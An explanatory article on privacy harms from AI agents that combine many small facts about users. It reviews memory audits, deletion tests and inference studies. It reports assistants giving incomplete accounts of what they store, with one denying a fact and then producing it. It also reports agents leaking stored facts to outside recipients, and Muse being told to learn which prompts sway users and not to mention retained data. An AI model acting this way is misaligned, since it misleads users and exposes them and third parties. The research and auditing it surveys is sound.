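# Aggregation harms from personal AI agents that build a detailed model of their user

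## What is a personal agent, and what is its model of the user?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person over time, using that person's messages, files, calendar and accounts. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, it takes several steps towards a goal. If asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon, it may compare flights, pay for one and add it to the calendar. It also keeps information between sessions. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on how these systems search their memory, treats this persistence as their defining feature, with saved memories, settings and a history of tool use steering the agent alongside the user's latest message.

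New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a think-tank brief, distinguishes personal agents from workplace agents, which handle jobs such as procurement, and from infrastructure agents in systems such as transport or public benefits. A personal agent may see its user's work, health, money, family and shopping, possibly for years, while a procurement agent sees only one part of an employee's life. *nanoMuse* (2026), which describes an open-source personal agent, predicts that an agent with years of memory will hold the most complete record of its user that exists.

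Most of that record consists of small facts, each harmless when the user gave it. Together, they can reveal something the user never said.

### How one fact moves through an agent's memory

A personal agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Talking to the model almost never changes it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes three things that people lump together as "memory". The first is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine its output. The second is the context, the text given to the model during the current exchange. The third is whatever the surrounding application keeps for later. When an agent seems to remember its user, the application has usually saved some notes and pasted them back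 into the context.

Those notes make up the memory store, the records an agent saves from past sessions to use later. Early systems kept whole conversations. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took too much space and buried the useful parts in noise, so newer systems pick out what seems worth keeping, then revise or delete it as things change. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the stages writing, managing and reading, while *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls them formation, evolution and retrieval. Both describe the same cycle, in which the agent writes a record, updates it, retrieves it and answers.

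Take an imaginary user, Ana, who asks her agent to clear a weekly 3 p.m. slot in her calendar.

The agent moves a standing meeting for Ana and writes a short record, such as "Ana keeps a weekly slot free at 3 p.m.", even if she didn't ask it to remember anything. Some systems write these records during the conversation. Others write them afterwards, in a background process like the one in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which reviews many conversations and extracts a set of memories.

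Later the agent may update the record. If Ana moves her slot to another day, the old entry is wrong and the agent should replace it. In OpenAI's example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after July, a note that the user went. The agent can also merge entries, so the 3 p.m. slot might end up in a general paragraph about Ana's week, next to facts from other conversations.

A month later, a colleague proposes a meeting and Ana asks the agent to find a time. The application searches the memory store for relevant records and retrieves some of them into the model's context. Many systems search by meaning, comparing numerical representations of the request and of each record, so they can find records that share no words with the request. In Loomba and Leong's example, a request for dinner suggestions brings up an old note about a gluten allergy.

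Finally, the model uses everything in its context to write a reply, and offers the colleague ten o'clock. Ana's fact has now had an effect outside the memory store, even if the reply doesn't mention 3 p.m.

Each step an agent takes can reveal something about its user. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) follows a medical restriction through a scheduling assistant. The company hosting the memory can see that the agent looked something up. The booking service sees the time the agent chose. A future session can recover the restriction from a summary the agent made from the original note, so deleting the note may not erase the information.

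### Saved memories, past chats and connected accounts

A personal agent can draw on saved memories, past chats and connected accounts. Saved memories are the easiest for the user to inspect because they are short entries that the user can read, correct or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as a list of topic files. Past chats are transcripts, which an agent may be able to search even if it saved no memories from them. Connected accounts hold mail, calendars, photos and files, most of which the user or somebody else created without thinking that an agent might read them.

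The agent often searches connected accounts afresh for each request. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google's assistant handles a request for restaurants near the user's hotel on a coming trip. It looks in recent email for the booking, and also for past restaurant reservations that show what the user likes, so nobody needs to have compiled a profile of the user's tastes in advance. The system has to select pieces of data each time because one person's emails and photos can exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude.

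So the list of saved memories is a poor guide to what an agent can work out. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary shown to users may not include every detail or source the memory feature can use, and that deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it. Ana might open her settings, find a line about preferring morning meetings, and conclude that her agent knows very little about her, while a bus route she asked about in the spring is still in a transcript.

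"User model" should be defined broadly, as everything an agent holds or can readily conclude about its user, whether the user said it or the agent inferred it. Part of it may be stored in a file. The rest is whatever the agent could produce, on request or by accident, from the material it can access.

### What the user said and what the agent inferred

An inference here is a conclusion about a person drawn from other facts, not stated by that person. Saved memories contain many inferences, and Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, say that an agent's memories are typically inferences, stored as ordinary sentences. They imagine an agent that notices its user going to the pub after days with more than three hours of meetings, and starts reserving a table whenever the calendar fills up. The user never mentioned the habit, and might be trying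 to drink less.

Inferences can also be wrong. Venkatachary reports that Google's system may take a receipt for heavy metal tickets as evidence of the user's taste when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. Loomba and Leong describe a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake. A system that infers too much from this request concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Once the agent saves such a guess alongside what the user actually said, the guess continues to affect recommendations.

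An agent can also reach a conclusion without storing it. The best evidence comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* wrote 288 synthetic user histories. Each history supports a sensitive fact about the user that no single session supports alone. They call the risk that an agent will infer such a fact cross-session inference. In one version of the test, they bypassed the memory systems and gave a model the word-for-word transcripts. They then set it an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact and told it not to volunteer private facts the task did not need. In 66 of the 288 cases (22.9%), the model stated the complete sensitive fact in at least two of three attempts. It never did so without any history.

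That version of the test had no memory store, so the model put the conclusion together from the raw text. The main tests used a small model, with about nine billion parameters, and the researchers built each history so that the conclusion could be found, so the 22.9% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens to real users. But the result means that a provider could check every saved record for sensitive statements, find none, and still have an agent that tells a letting agency about somebody's debts.

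### Aggregation and aggregation harm

Aggregation means combining facts that a person gave separately. The legal scholar Daniel Solove classed it as a distinct privacy problem in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2005). Open Rights Group's summary of that article, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, quotes his explanation that scraps of data that mean little separately add up to a portrait of someone, which may include things she never thought anyone would learn from them. *The Nothing-to-Hide Argument* (Solove, 2011) gives an example. Buying a book about cancer shows an interest in the disease, and people buy wigs for many reasons. If one person buys both, an observer can infer that this person has cancer and is going through chemotherapy.

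Aggregation is not harmful in itself, and it is a large part of what people want from an agent. For example, an agent aggregates facts when it plans a trip around a hotel booking, a flight time and a taste for quiet restaurants. An aggregation harm is a harm or wrong that comes from facts being held together and would not come from any of them alone. Harm here means damage such as a lost job. The definition also includes wrongs because keeping a record about people might mistreat them even if they never notice any effect.

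Aggregation harm is easy to confuse with two other problems. One is the leak of a single secret. Suppose Ana had written to her agent, "I have a rehab appointment at three," and the agent had forwarded that message to her manager. That would be serious, but the harm would come from one fact reaching the wrong person. A filter for health information could have caught that message, whereas with aggregation there may be no single message that reveals the secret.

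Memorisation is a different problem. A language model sometimes reproduces passages of its training data, which may include personal details about people who have never used it. Those details are stored in the model's parameters, where they are hard to find and even harder to remove. A personal agent aggregates one user's notes, chats and accounts, and Loomba and Leong point out that saved information of this kind is typically kept in storage where the provider can search, correct and delete it. The two problems can overlap because a provider may also train on what users tell it. OpenAI, for example, may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches that setting off.

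### Ana's four requests

Over three months, Ana asks her agent to clear a weekly 3 p.m. slot, find a bus to a medical building, suggest an alcohol-free wine, and later draft a letter explaining a gap in her employment.

Together, the requests suggest that Ana is in treatment for alcohol dependence, which she never mentioned. Any one of them alone could easily have another explanation. The slot could be for a piano lesson, and people go to medical buildings to see dentists. People buy alcohol-free wine because they are driving or because a guest doesn't drink, and they have career gaps for many reasons.

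Ana's requests only suggest this conclusion, and they would fit a difficult pregnancy fairly well too. In one of the examples that Yang and colleagues give, the clues almost prove the point. One session contains the date of an appointment, another contains the code used to book it, and a later one contains a public directory entry showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Ana's requests include no such connecting evidence. Solove calls the general problem distortion, and gives the example of a novelist who buys books on making methamphetamine to research a character and comes under suspicion of running a lab. Ana could lose a job over a wrong conclusion as easily as over a right one.

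The agent also could not have spotted the danger at the start, because when it wrote the record about the 3 p.m. slot, Ana had not yet made her requests about the bus, the wine and the letter. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that existing lists of sensitive data work poorly for agents, because an agent may infer something sensitive even when nobody has disclosed anything sensitive. A rule against storing health information would not clearly have applied to any of Ana's four requests, except perhaps the one about the bus.

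### Whose interests are at stake

Ana gets the help and bears most of the risk. The provider, the company that runs the agent, usually holds the memory store and decides what the agent saves by default. The provider's interests only partly overlap with Ana's. For New America, any assessment of an agent's risks starts with whether it serves the user, the developer or the platform.

Outsiders may also get hold of all or part of the record. Thieves can breach it, litigants can subpoena it, and Frazier and Joseph add that a future employer might pay for access. Some outsiders receive information through the agent's normal operation. In New America's example, a user asks for help finding a physical therapist, and the agent later draws on that search, unprompted, while the user is applying for disability accommodations.

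The people Ana talks about have the least control over what an agent infers. Her mail and messages describe colleagues, friends and relatives, and the agent can draw inferences about them as readily as about her. If her sister emails her about a divorce, the agent can read the email through Ana's connected account. The sister cannot see what the agent infers from it, and she has no settings page where she can delete those inferences.

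## What do today's assistants keep about their users?

European law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and researchers have used that right to find out what ChatGPT saves about its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined chat histories requested and donated by 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The files recorded each time ChatGPT added an entry to its memory store. There were 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 users.

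### What ChatGPT saves unprompted

Users had asked for only 84 of those entries (4%), and ChatGPT wrote the rest unprompted. The researchers found the requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they may have missed a few with different wording.

The 96% figure doesn't measure how many memories people objected to. A vegetarian may be glad that she doesn't have to repeat herself, but she usually didn't decide that ChatGPT should save the fact or how it should word it. ChatGPT was also fairly selective. In conversations where it saved anything, it did so after about one message in eleven.

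The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries by content, and it labelled 28% of them as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That figure is probably too low, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes nearly everything in a memory store tied to one account. It is a better estimate of the share of entries with conspicuous details, such as names, but still a rough one, since the model agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

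The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation. These categories made up 7% of entries, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's documentation at the time said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. Users' requests can't account for all of these entries, because there were about 140 of them and users had made only 84 requests of any kind.

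Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of entries contained psychological information, but nearly three quarters of those entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Some entries were more intimate, such as one noting that the user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

The main accuracy figure is that 84% of memories were grounded in what users had said. The researchers calculated it by checking how much of each memory's wording also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. A mistaken memory could therefore help to "ground" a later one. When they compared memories only with the message that triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%.

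A separate, more informative test used GPT-4o to check whether each memory followed from the user's history. It classified 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which was a reasonable guess. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

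### Health information in memory

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a larger study of the same kind in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In February 2026 they collected 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users, along with 7,051 memory entries from 766 of them. They searched for users' requests to remember something, in several languages and allowing for typos, and found that ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of the entries unprompted. This is close to the 96% found in Europe and the United States, which was evidently not a chance result.

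The study's health figures are weak evidence that ChatGPT is more likely to save health information than other information. A language model labelled 21% of conversations and 41% of memory entries as containing health disclosures, but 62% of the "health" entries in memory belonged to a category for age, gender or occupation. Those details count as health information only if the user gave them to explain a medical question. The same model rated 82% of all memory entries as posing no privacy risk, and these must include at least half of the entries it had labelled as health disclosures.

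In Zaman and Hoque's data, high or extreme risks made up 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries, and symptom descriptions made up a smaller share of the health disclosures in memory than in the chats. These results don't support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic details.

ChatGPT may change the meaning of a fact when it saves it. A user who mentions a cough and a fever during one bad week may end up with an entry that describes a persistent condition. Some entries also combine details. One example, in which the researchers changed the identifying facts, records that a 52-year-old runs a commercial farm and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. Anyone who read that entry and knew the area could probably identify the farmer without piecing together separate entries.

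Both studies mostly scored entries one at a time, so they show how much information ChatGPT keeps but not what someone could conclude from all of it combined. They would probably have rated each of Ana's four requests as low-risk.

### Testing five assistants with invented people

Donated histories show only what a company chooses to export. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) instead planted the facts themselves. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, including a favourite food, a passport number, a medical condition and a history of drug use. They chose rare values where possible, so a correct answer probably meant that the assistant had remembered it.

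In June and July 2026, the researchers fed these details to free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The details came up during ordinary tasks such as drafting emails and planning a budget, and the invented users never asked the assistant to remember anything.

The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. To look for each attribute, they read the product's user-facing memory page, if it had one, then asked the assistant in general terms what it remembered, and finally asked about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these steps revealed it.

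ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 attributes (80.7%) and Claude stored 26 (31.3%). An assistant that stored few attributes overall could still store sensitive ones, as Claude did with all the financial attributes.

| Assistant | Attributes stored | Attributes shown on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed the fact, with only chats deleted | Direct questions that revealed the fact, with chats and memories deleted |
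|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

The two approximate figures for Replika are calculated from the averages that Jarin and colleagues give for all five products. The last two columns are lower than the first because they show the share of individual answers that revealed an attribute, whereas the first counts an attribute as stored if it turned up at least once.

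The researchers also supplied the facts in pasted text. People often paste an email or a note into an assistant and ask for a summary, and the text may contain wording that the assistant takes as an instruction to save something. With such text, Copilot's total rose from 39.8% to 65.1% and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude, which had saved no identifiers before, now saved half of them, including email addresses and phone numbers.

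### What users can see

On average, asking about attributes by name revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page showed. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT. It was 30 for Gemini and 35 for Copilot, because the researchers found no planted facts displayed in either product. Without those two, the average would be about 14 points.

Claude's memory page showed 21 attributes and direct questions also revealed 21, so its gap was zero. But all methods together revealed 26, which means the page left out five attributes that the assistant could produce when asked.

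General questions worked no better. When the researchers asked the assistants what they remembered, ChatGPT mentioned 31.3% of the attributes and Claude only 6.0%. Even precise questions could fail. Copilot said it did not have one user's date of birth, then supplied it when a differently worded prompt required it. In one test, Replika revealed no health details when asked directly, but produced them when the researchers gave it a task that needed them.

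The gap doesn't prove that companies keep a second, hidden file, because an assistant might have drawn some answers from old chats if those chats were deleted slowly or incompletely. The effect on the user is much the same either way, but if a company keeps a hidden file, it should show more of what it saves, and if the cause is deletion, it should fix how it deletes chats.

### What survived deletion

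In the last stage, the researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. Every assistant still produced some of the planted facts in at least one version of the test. ChatGPT answered 26.7% of direct questions correctly, down from 35.0%. The facts that survived included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and an estrangement from the user's parents.

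Guessing could account for part of this. Names and diseases are hard to guess because each one is rare, but relationship status has only a few likely answers. In the accounts that had received the pasted text, ChatGPT still revealed mainly sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household details, which are easier to guess. The experiment did not check for guessing by putting the same questions to a new account that had never received the facts. Still, it seems very unlikely that ChatGPT named ulcerative colitis by luck.

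A more serious possibility is that the researchers didn't wait long enough for the deletions to take effect. They waited two days because providers warn that deletions take time to spread through their systems. Copilot's results suggest that something irregular happened. After deletion, its score barely changed in the accounts with ordinary chats, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% in the accounts with pasted text. The same delete button is unlikely to work so differently in the two cases, so perhaps one deletion failed or was still in progress, or Microsoft changed the product between the two runs. The test may also have contaminated its own results, because an answer that reveals a fact becomes part of a new chat, and an assistant with its memory still on could retrieve that fact for the next question.

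A repeat of the test after a month, with new accounts for comparison, would settle most of this. For now, the results are good evidence that deleted facts can resurface two days later and weak evidence that they stay for good. Claude and Gemini came close to zero in the accounts with ordinary chats, so the problem does not seem to be inherent in assistants that remember. (The researchers could not find Gemini's option for deleting all memories at once, and used another route that Google recommends.)

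Other limits apply to the whole audit. It used only two invented people, both of whom disclosed far more in a few weeks than most users would. The researchers tested only free accounts. They also had to leave out Meta AI and Perplexity, which dropped their long-term memory features during the study. Using a language model to grade the answers is a smaller worry, since GPT-4.1 matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 responses.

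### Facts that reach other people

Stored facts matter more when an agent can act on them. Jarin and colleagues tested this only with Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own. They counted an email as a leak if it gave an outside recipient a personal fact that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation, which left long-term memory as the only likely source.

Gemini leaked the fact in 31.9% of attempts, and it leaked 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. The emails revealed a home address, a mother's maiden name, emergency treatment after a miscarriage, and drinking that led to blackouts. Gemini leaked only about 10% of identifiers such as account and document numbers.

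The researchers used prompts designed to bring out the stored facts, in accounts that had received the pasted text, so the result doesn't mean that a third of Gemini's everyday emails give away secrets. The test does show that stored facts can end up in emails. It also shows the weakness of a safeguard built around identifiers, because a miscarriage can be mentioned in many ways and is harder to recognise than a passport number.

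All of these leaks involved facts the user had stated. An agent that also combines facts, as the model did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, could send a recipient something the user had never written down.

### Muse and its pages on other people

Meta's personal agent Muse, released in September 2026, can read a user's email, Instagram account and other sources, and it organises what it finds by person rather than saving scattered facts. TIME, which reviewed Muse's internal instructions, reports in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) that every hour the agent updates its records on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, even if those people don't use Muse.

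Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays WIRED's findings about the instructions Meta gives Muse. WIRED obtained the instructions from Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher who had extracted them. They call for a page on every person in the user's life, including colleagues and people the user only follows. Each page has headings for facts, history, the relationship, things in common, open threads and ways to strengthen the relationship. Muse may record where someone lives, a past conflict, how close that person is to the user and what their relationship seems to need.

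The agent would presumably keep a page on Ana's sister, who emailed Ana about a divorce. The page would include that email, the sister's birthday and job, and any quarrels Ana had mentioned to the agent. Whether keeping this page wrongs the sister is a separate question from whether it ever harms her.

Muse also draws conclusions about its own user. TIME found instructions for it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to learn which prompts work on them. One example was a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. But Meta also tells Muse to rely on evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page.

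A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers what matters to users, including information about others that they choose to share. But a user who connects an inbox does not choose each piece of information about others that it contains. The company also says it does not pass the data to its advertising system or to other users' agents, although Muse sends Meta general lessons, with identifying details removed, to improve the product.

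The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to do, but not how full or accurate the pages are in practice. Nobody has yet audited Muse the way Jarin and colleagues audited the other five assistants.

### Defaults and controls

Jarin and colleagues report that in mid-2026 memory was on by default in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Replika and Grok, but not in Mistral's assistant. Users can switch it off if they know it is on. ChatGPT can display a notice when it saves a memory, but in Zaman and Hoque's trials the notice did not always appear.

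Clearing an assistant's memory often takes two steps. In ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, researchers had to delete past chats through one set of controls and saved memories through another.

Muse gives its users unusually good access to its files. They can browse the agent's notes and instructions, export a copy, disconnect accounts and tell Muse to forget something, though the original message may stay in the chat. TIME found that Meta instructs Muse not to point this out. Meta has said it will offer encryption later in 2026 that would prevent even Meta from reading a user's Muse data.

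Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's list of individual memories with a "Memory Summary" as the default view. Users can switch back to the old list, but as far as the two researchers could tell, the data export no longer includes the individual memories. Both studies of donated ChatGPT histories counted those entries, so outsiders may not be able to repeat either study on the current product.

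## How do harmless facts combine into a sensitive one?

Separate facts can add up to a sensitive one in three main ways. Linkage ties separate records to one person through a shared name, code, date or other cue. Statistical inference combines weak clues until one explanation becomes likely. Cross-session inference joins clues from different conversations, such as a booking code from one and a directory from another showing what the code means.

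Linking facts to the same person and drawing inferences from them often work together. To conclude that Ana is in treatment, someone would have to know that the same person asked about the bus and the wine, and then judge how likely treatment is compared with other explanations.

### Linkage

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Thousands of people share each of these facts, but very few share all three. There are about 58,000 possible combinations of gender and birth date for people up to the age of 80, so in a zip code with 10,000 residents, most people have a combination to themselves (about 84% of them, if births were spread evenly).

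This lets someone match two lists. Medical records may omit names but include those three facts, and a voter roll may list the same facts next to a name. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) attributes a lower figure to Sweeney, about half the population, for location, gender and date of birth. The difference probably comes from how precisely the location is known, since a town usually has more residents than a zip code.

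Later researchers found the same pattern in other data. A few film ratings were enough to link anonymous Netflix accounts to public IMDb profiles, and knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. These attacks needed structured data, with the same kinds of facts in both datasets. Otherwise, someone had to spend hours on each target.

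Language models have made it cheap to identify people by combining details from their posts. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each person cost $1 to $4 to process. Most pseudonymous users would be harder to identify, because the people in this test weren't trying to hide who they were. In a smaller test on redacted interviews, the agent apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

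The linking fact can be very obscure. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li show that ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

With a personal agent, most of the linking is already done. Ana's requests about the bus, the wine and the letter are all in one account under her name, so nobody has to prove that they came from the same person. The agent still has to work out which facts in the account are about Ana. The account also contains her sister's email about a divorce, and an agent that attributed the divorce to Ana would reason from a false premise.

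### Adding up weak clues

Once the requests are linked, someone still has to interpret them. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how quickly weak clues can add up. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

Suppose 2% of users like Ana are in treatment for alcohol dependence, which is odds of 1 to 49. Each clue multiplies those odds by how many times more common it is among people in treatment than among everyone else. If 20% of people in treatment ask for a bus to a medical building in a given three months, and 5% of other people do, that clue multiplies the odds by 4. Suppose the alcohol-free wine multiplies them by 5 and the letter about a gap in employment by 6. The example leaves out the weekly 3 p.m. slot because it is so ordinary.

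| Evidence considered | Factor | Odds of treatment | Probability of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Bus only | 4 | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Wine only | 5 | 5 to 49 | 9.3% |
| Letter only | 6 | 6 to 49 | 10.9% |
| All three, if independent | 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 | 120 to 49 | 71% |
| All three, if they overlap | 40 | 40 to 49 | 45% |

No clue alone raises the probability of treatment above 11%, but all three together raise it to 71%. In the order that Ana made the requests, the probability rises from 2% to 7.5%, then to 29%, then to 71%. The letter causes the largest increase because of what was already in the store. If the store had been empty, treatment would still be an unlikely explanation for the letter.

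Multiplying the factors is correct only if the clues are independent, both among people in treatment and among everyone else. Ana's clues probably aren't, because a single other cause, such as a difficult pregnancy, could produce all three. Among people who are not in treatment, the clues will then appear together more often than chance would predict. If the joint factor is 40 instead of 120, the probability is 45%. A fair-minded person wouldn't treat that as fact, but it is more than four times the probability from the strongest clue alone, and it might put off an employer.

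The result also depends heavily on how common treatment is among users like Ana. If only 0.2% of them were in treatment, then after three independent clues the probability that Ana is in treatment would be about 19%. An observer who ignores how rare a condition is will therefore attribute it to far too many people.

If a provider deleted every record that, on its own, makes a sensitive conclusion more likely than not, it would keep all three of Ana's records. Lowering the threshold to a 5% likelihood would remove all three, but the agent would also lose the bus requests of many people who are going to the dentist.

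### How well can models infer personal facts?

Language models don't need anyone to supply these factors, because they have already learned many associations between what people write and who those people are from their training text. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or the direct exposure of chats, so research on inferring personal facts is fairly thin.

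The best-known example from the early work, by Staab and colleagues, is a comment by someone who keeps getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The researchers tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, such as location, income and relationship status, from 520 Reddit profiles. The first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of the top three guesses up to 95%. However, the researchers made the answer key themselves by reading the profiles, so these figures measure agreement with a careful human reader.

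Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better answers to check inferences against because their participants reported their own details. They used 1,057 full ChatGPT histories, apparently those Zaman and Hoque collected. They removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

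The researchers measured the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model's guesses are right with the share of each group it finds. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Country may have been easier to guess than it sounds, because the filter didn't target place names and anyone who writes in Portuguese is probably one of the Brazilian participants.

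The model needed much more history to infer some of these facts than others. When it inferred a user's gender or country correctly, it typically reached its final answer within the first 5% of the messages, the smallest portion tested. Age typically took 70%. Even 5% of an average history is several dozen messages, so the result doesn't show that a single message is usually enough.

The model classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations show that it treated technical questions as signs of a young man, often a Western one. In terms of Ana's example, it used the wrong factors. A longer history would not necessarily help, because each additional question about software would push the model further towards the wrong answer.

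An agent with a memory can also record its own guesses about its user. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each based on a real respondent to a US census survey, and gave each one 80 sessions with an assistant. The model behind the assistant was then used to infer 24 attributes, including income, disability and citizenship, from summaries of the sessions. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 65% across models, with less weight given to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. When the researchers blocked messages in which users stated or confirmed an attribute, accuracy was still 51% to 58%.

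Lucky guesses must account for some of this, since several attributes have only two possible values. The comparison between assistants is more informative. The record of an assistant that consulted its memory during conversations revealed 5 to 8 percentage points more than that of an assistant that didn't.

Kaneko and colleagues traced the difference to a feedback loop. A user mentions changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant assumes they work shifts. The user confirms it and adds a detail, or doesn't object, and the next summary records it. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute, users' later disclosures of it fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict. Refusing to discuss a subject didn't reliably protect the simulated users, because the model's next guess tended to move towards the sensitive answer, such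 as having no health insurance.

A small pilot with real people had similar results. Eight participants each had 30 sessions about matters in their own lives, with instructions not to state any of eight personal attributes directly. The model still correctly identified three to six of the eight attributes for each participant. For seven participants, these included at least one that they didn't remember stating.

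A single conversation can also reveal a lot. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 80.4% of demographic and socioeconomic details and 74.6% of mental health details. But the speakers stated some of these details outright, so the figures partly measure reading comprehension rather than inference.

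### When the recipient makes the inference

People who receive facts from the agent can draw the sensitive conclusion even if the agent doesn't. If the agent books a hotel and asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the travel coordinator can work out that the user has diabetes.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InferPriv* with 950 combinations of an invented person, a sensitive condition and a routine task such as booking a flight. None of the tasks required the agent to act on the sensitive records. A second model, playing a curious but honest recipient, saw only the incoming request and the agent's reply, then made three guesses about the user.

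When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases. But the recipient inferred it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively, after the researchers subtracted the rate for users without the condition. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the names of illnesses would have caught almost none of these disclosures.

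Two details make the result less alarming. The researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any one revealed the condition, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Some of the cues, such as a mention of carrying insulin, also come close to stating the condition.

### Clues that reveal nothing alone

Each of Ana's requests reveals a little about her treatment. Even facts that individually reveal nothing about a question can settle it when combined.

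Two fair coins, flipped independently, have a 50% chance of matching. Seeing either coin alone doesn't change that chance, because the other is still equally likely to land either way, but seeing both reveals whether they match.

Mutual information makes this exact. It measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Call the two flips X and Y, and let M be whether they match. Then:

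- I(X; M) = 0 bits
- I(Y; M) = 0 bits
- I(X and Y; M) = 1 bit

An observer learns less from overlapping clues, like Ana's, than if the clues were independent. The coins are the opposite extreme, because the observer learns something only by combining them.

No check on individual records can guarantee that a memory store is safe. A filter could correctly find that each record reveals nothing about a secret, yet approve a set of records that together reveal it. A stricter filter would help only if it rejected records that reveal nothing on their own. The filter would have to check combinations, and 1,000 records form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. It would also have to account for records that don't exist yet.

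Everyday facts that are sensitive in combination usually reveal something on their own too. A booking code and its directory are almost an exception, because together they show which programme a patient attends, but neither does alone.

### Joining clues across sessions

Yang and colleagues built MemJoin, a test set of 288 synthetic histories, around such connections. They started from a secret and spread the facts that support it over four or five sessions.

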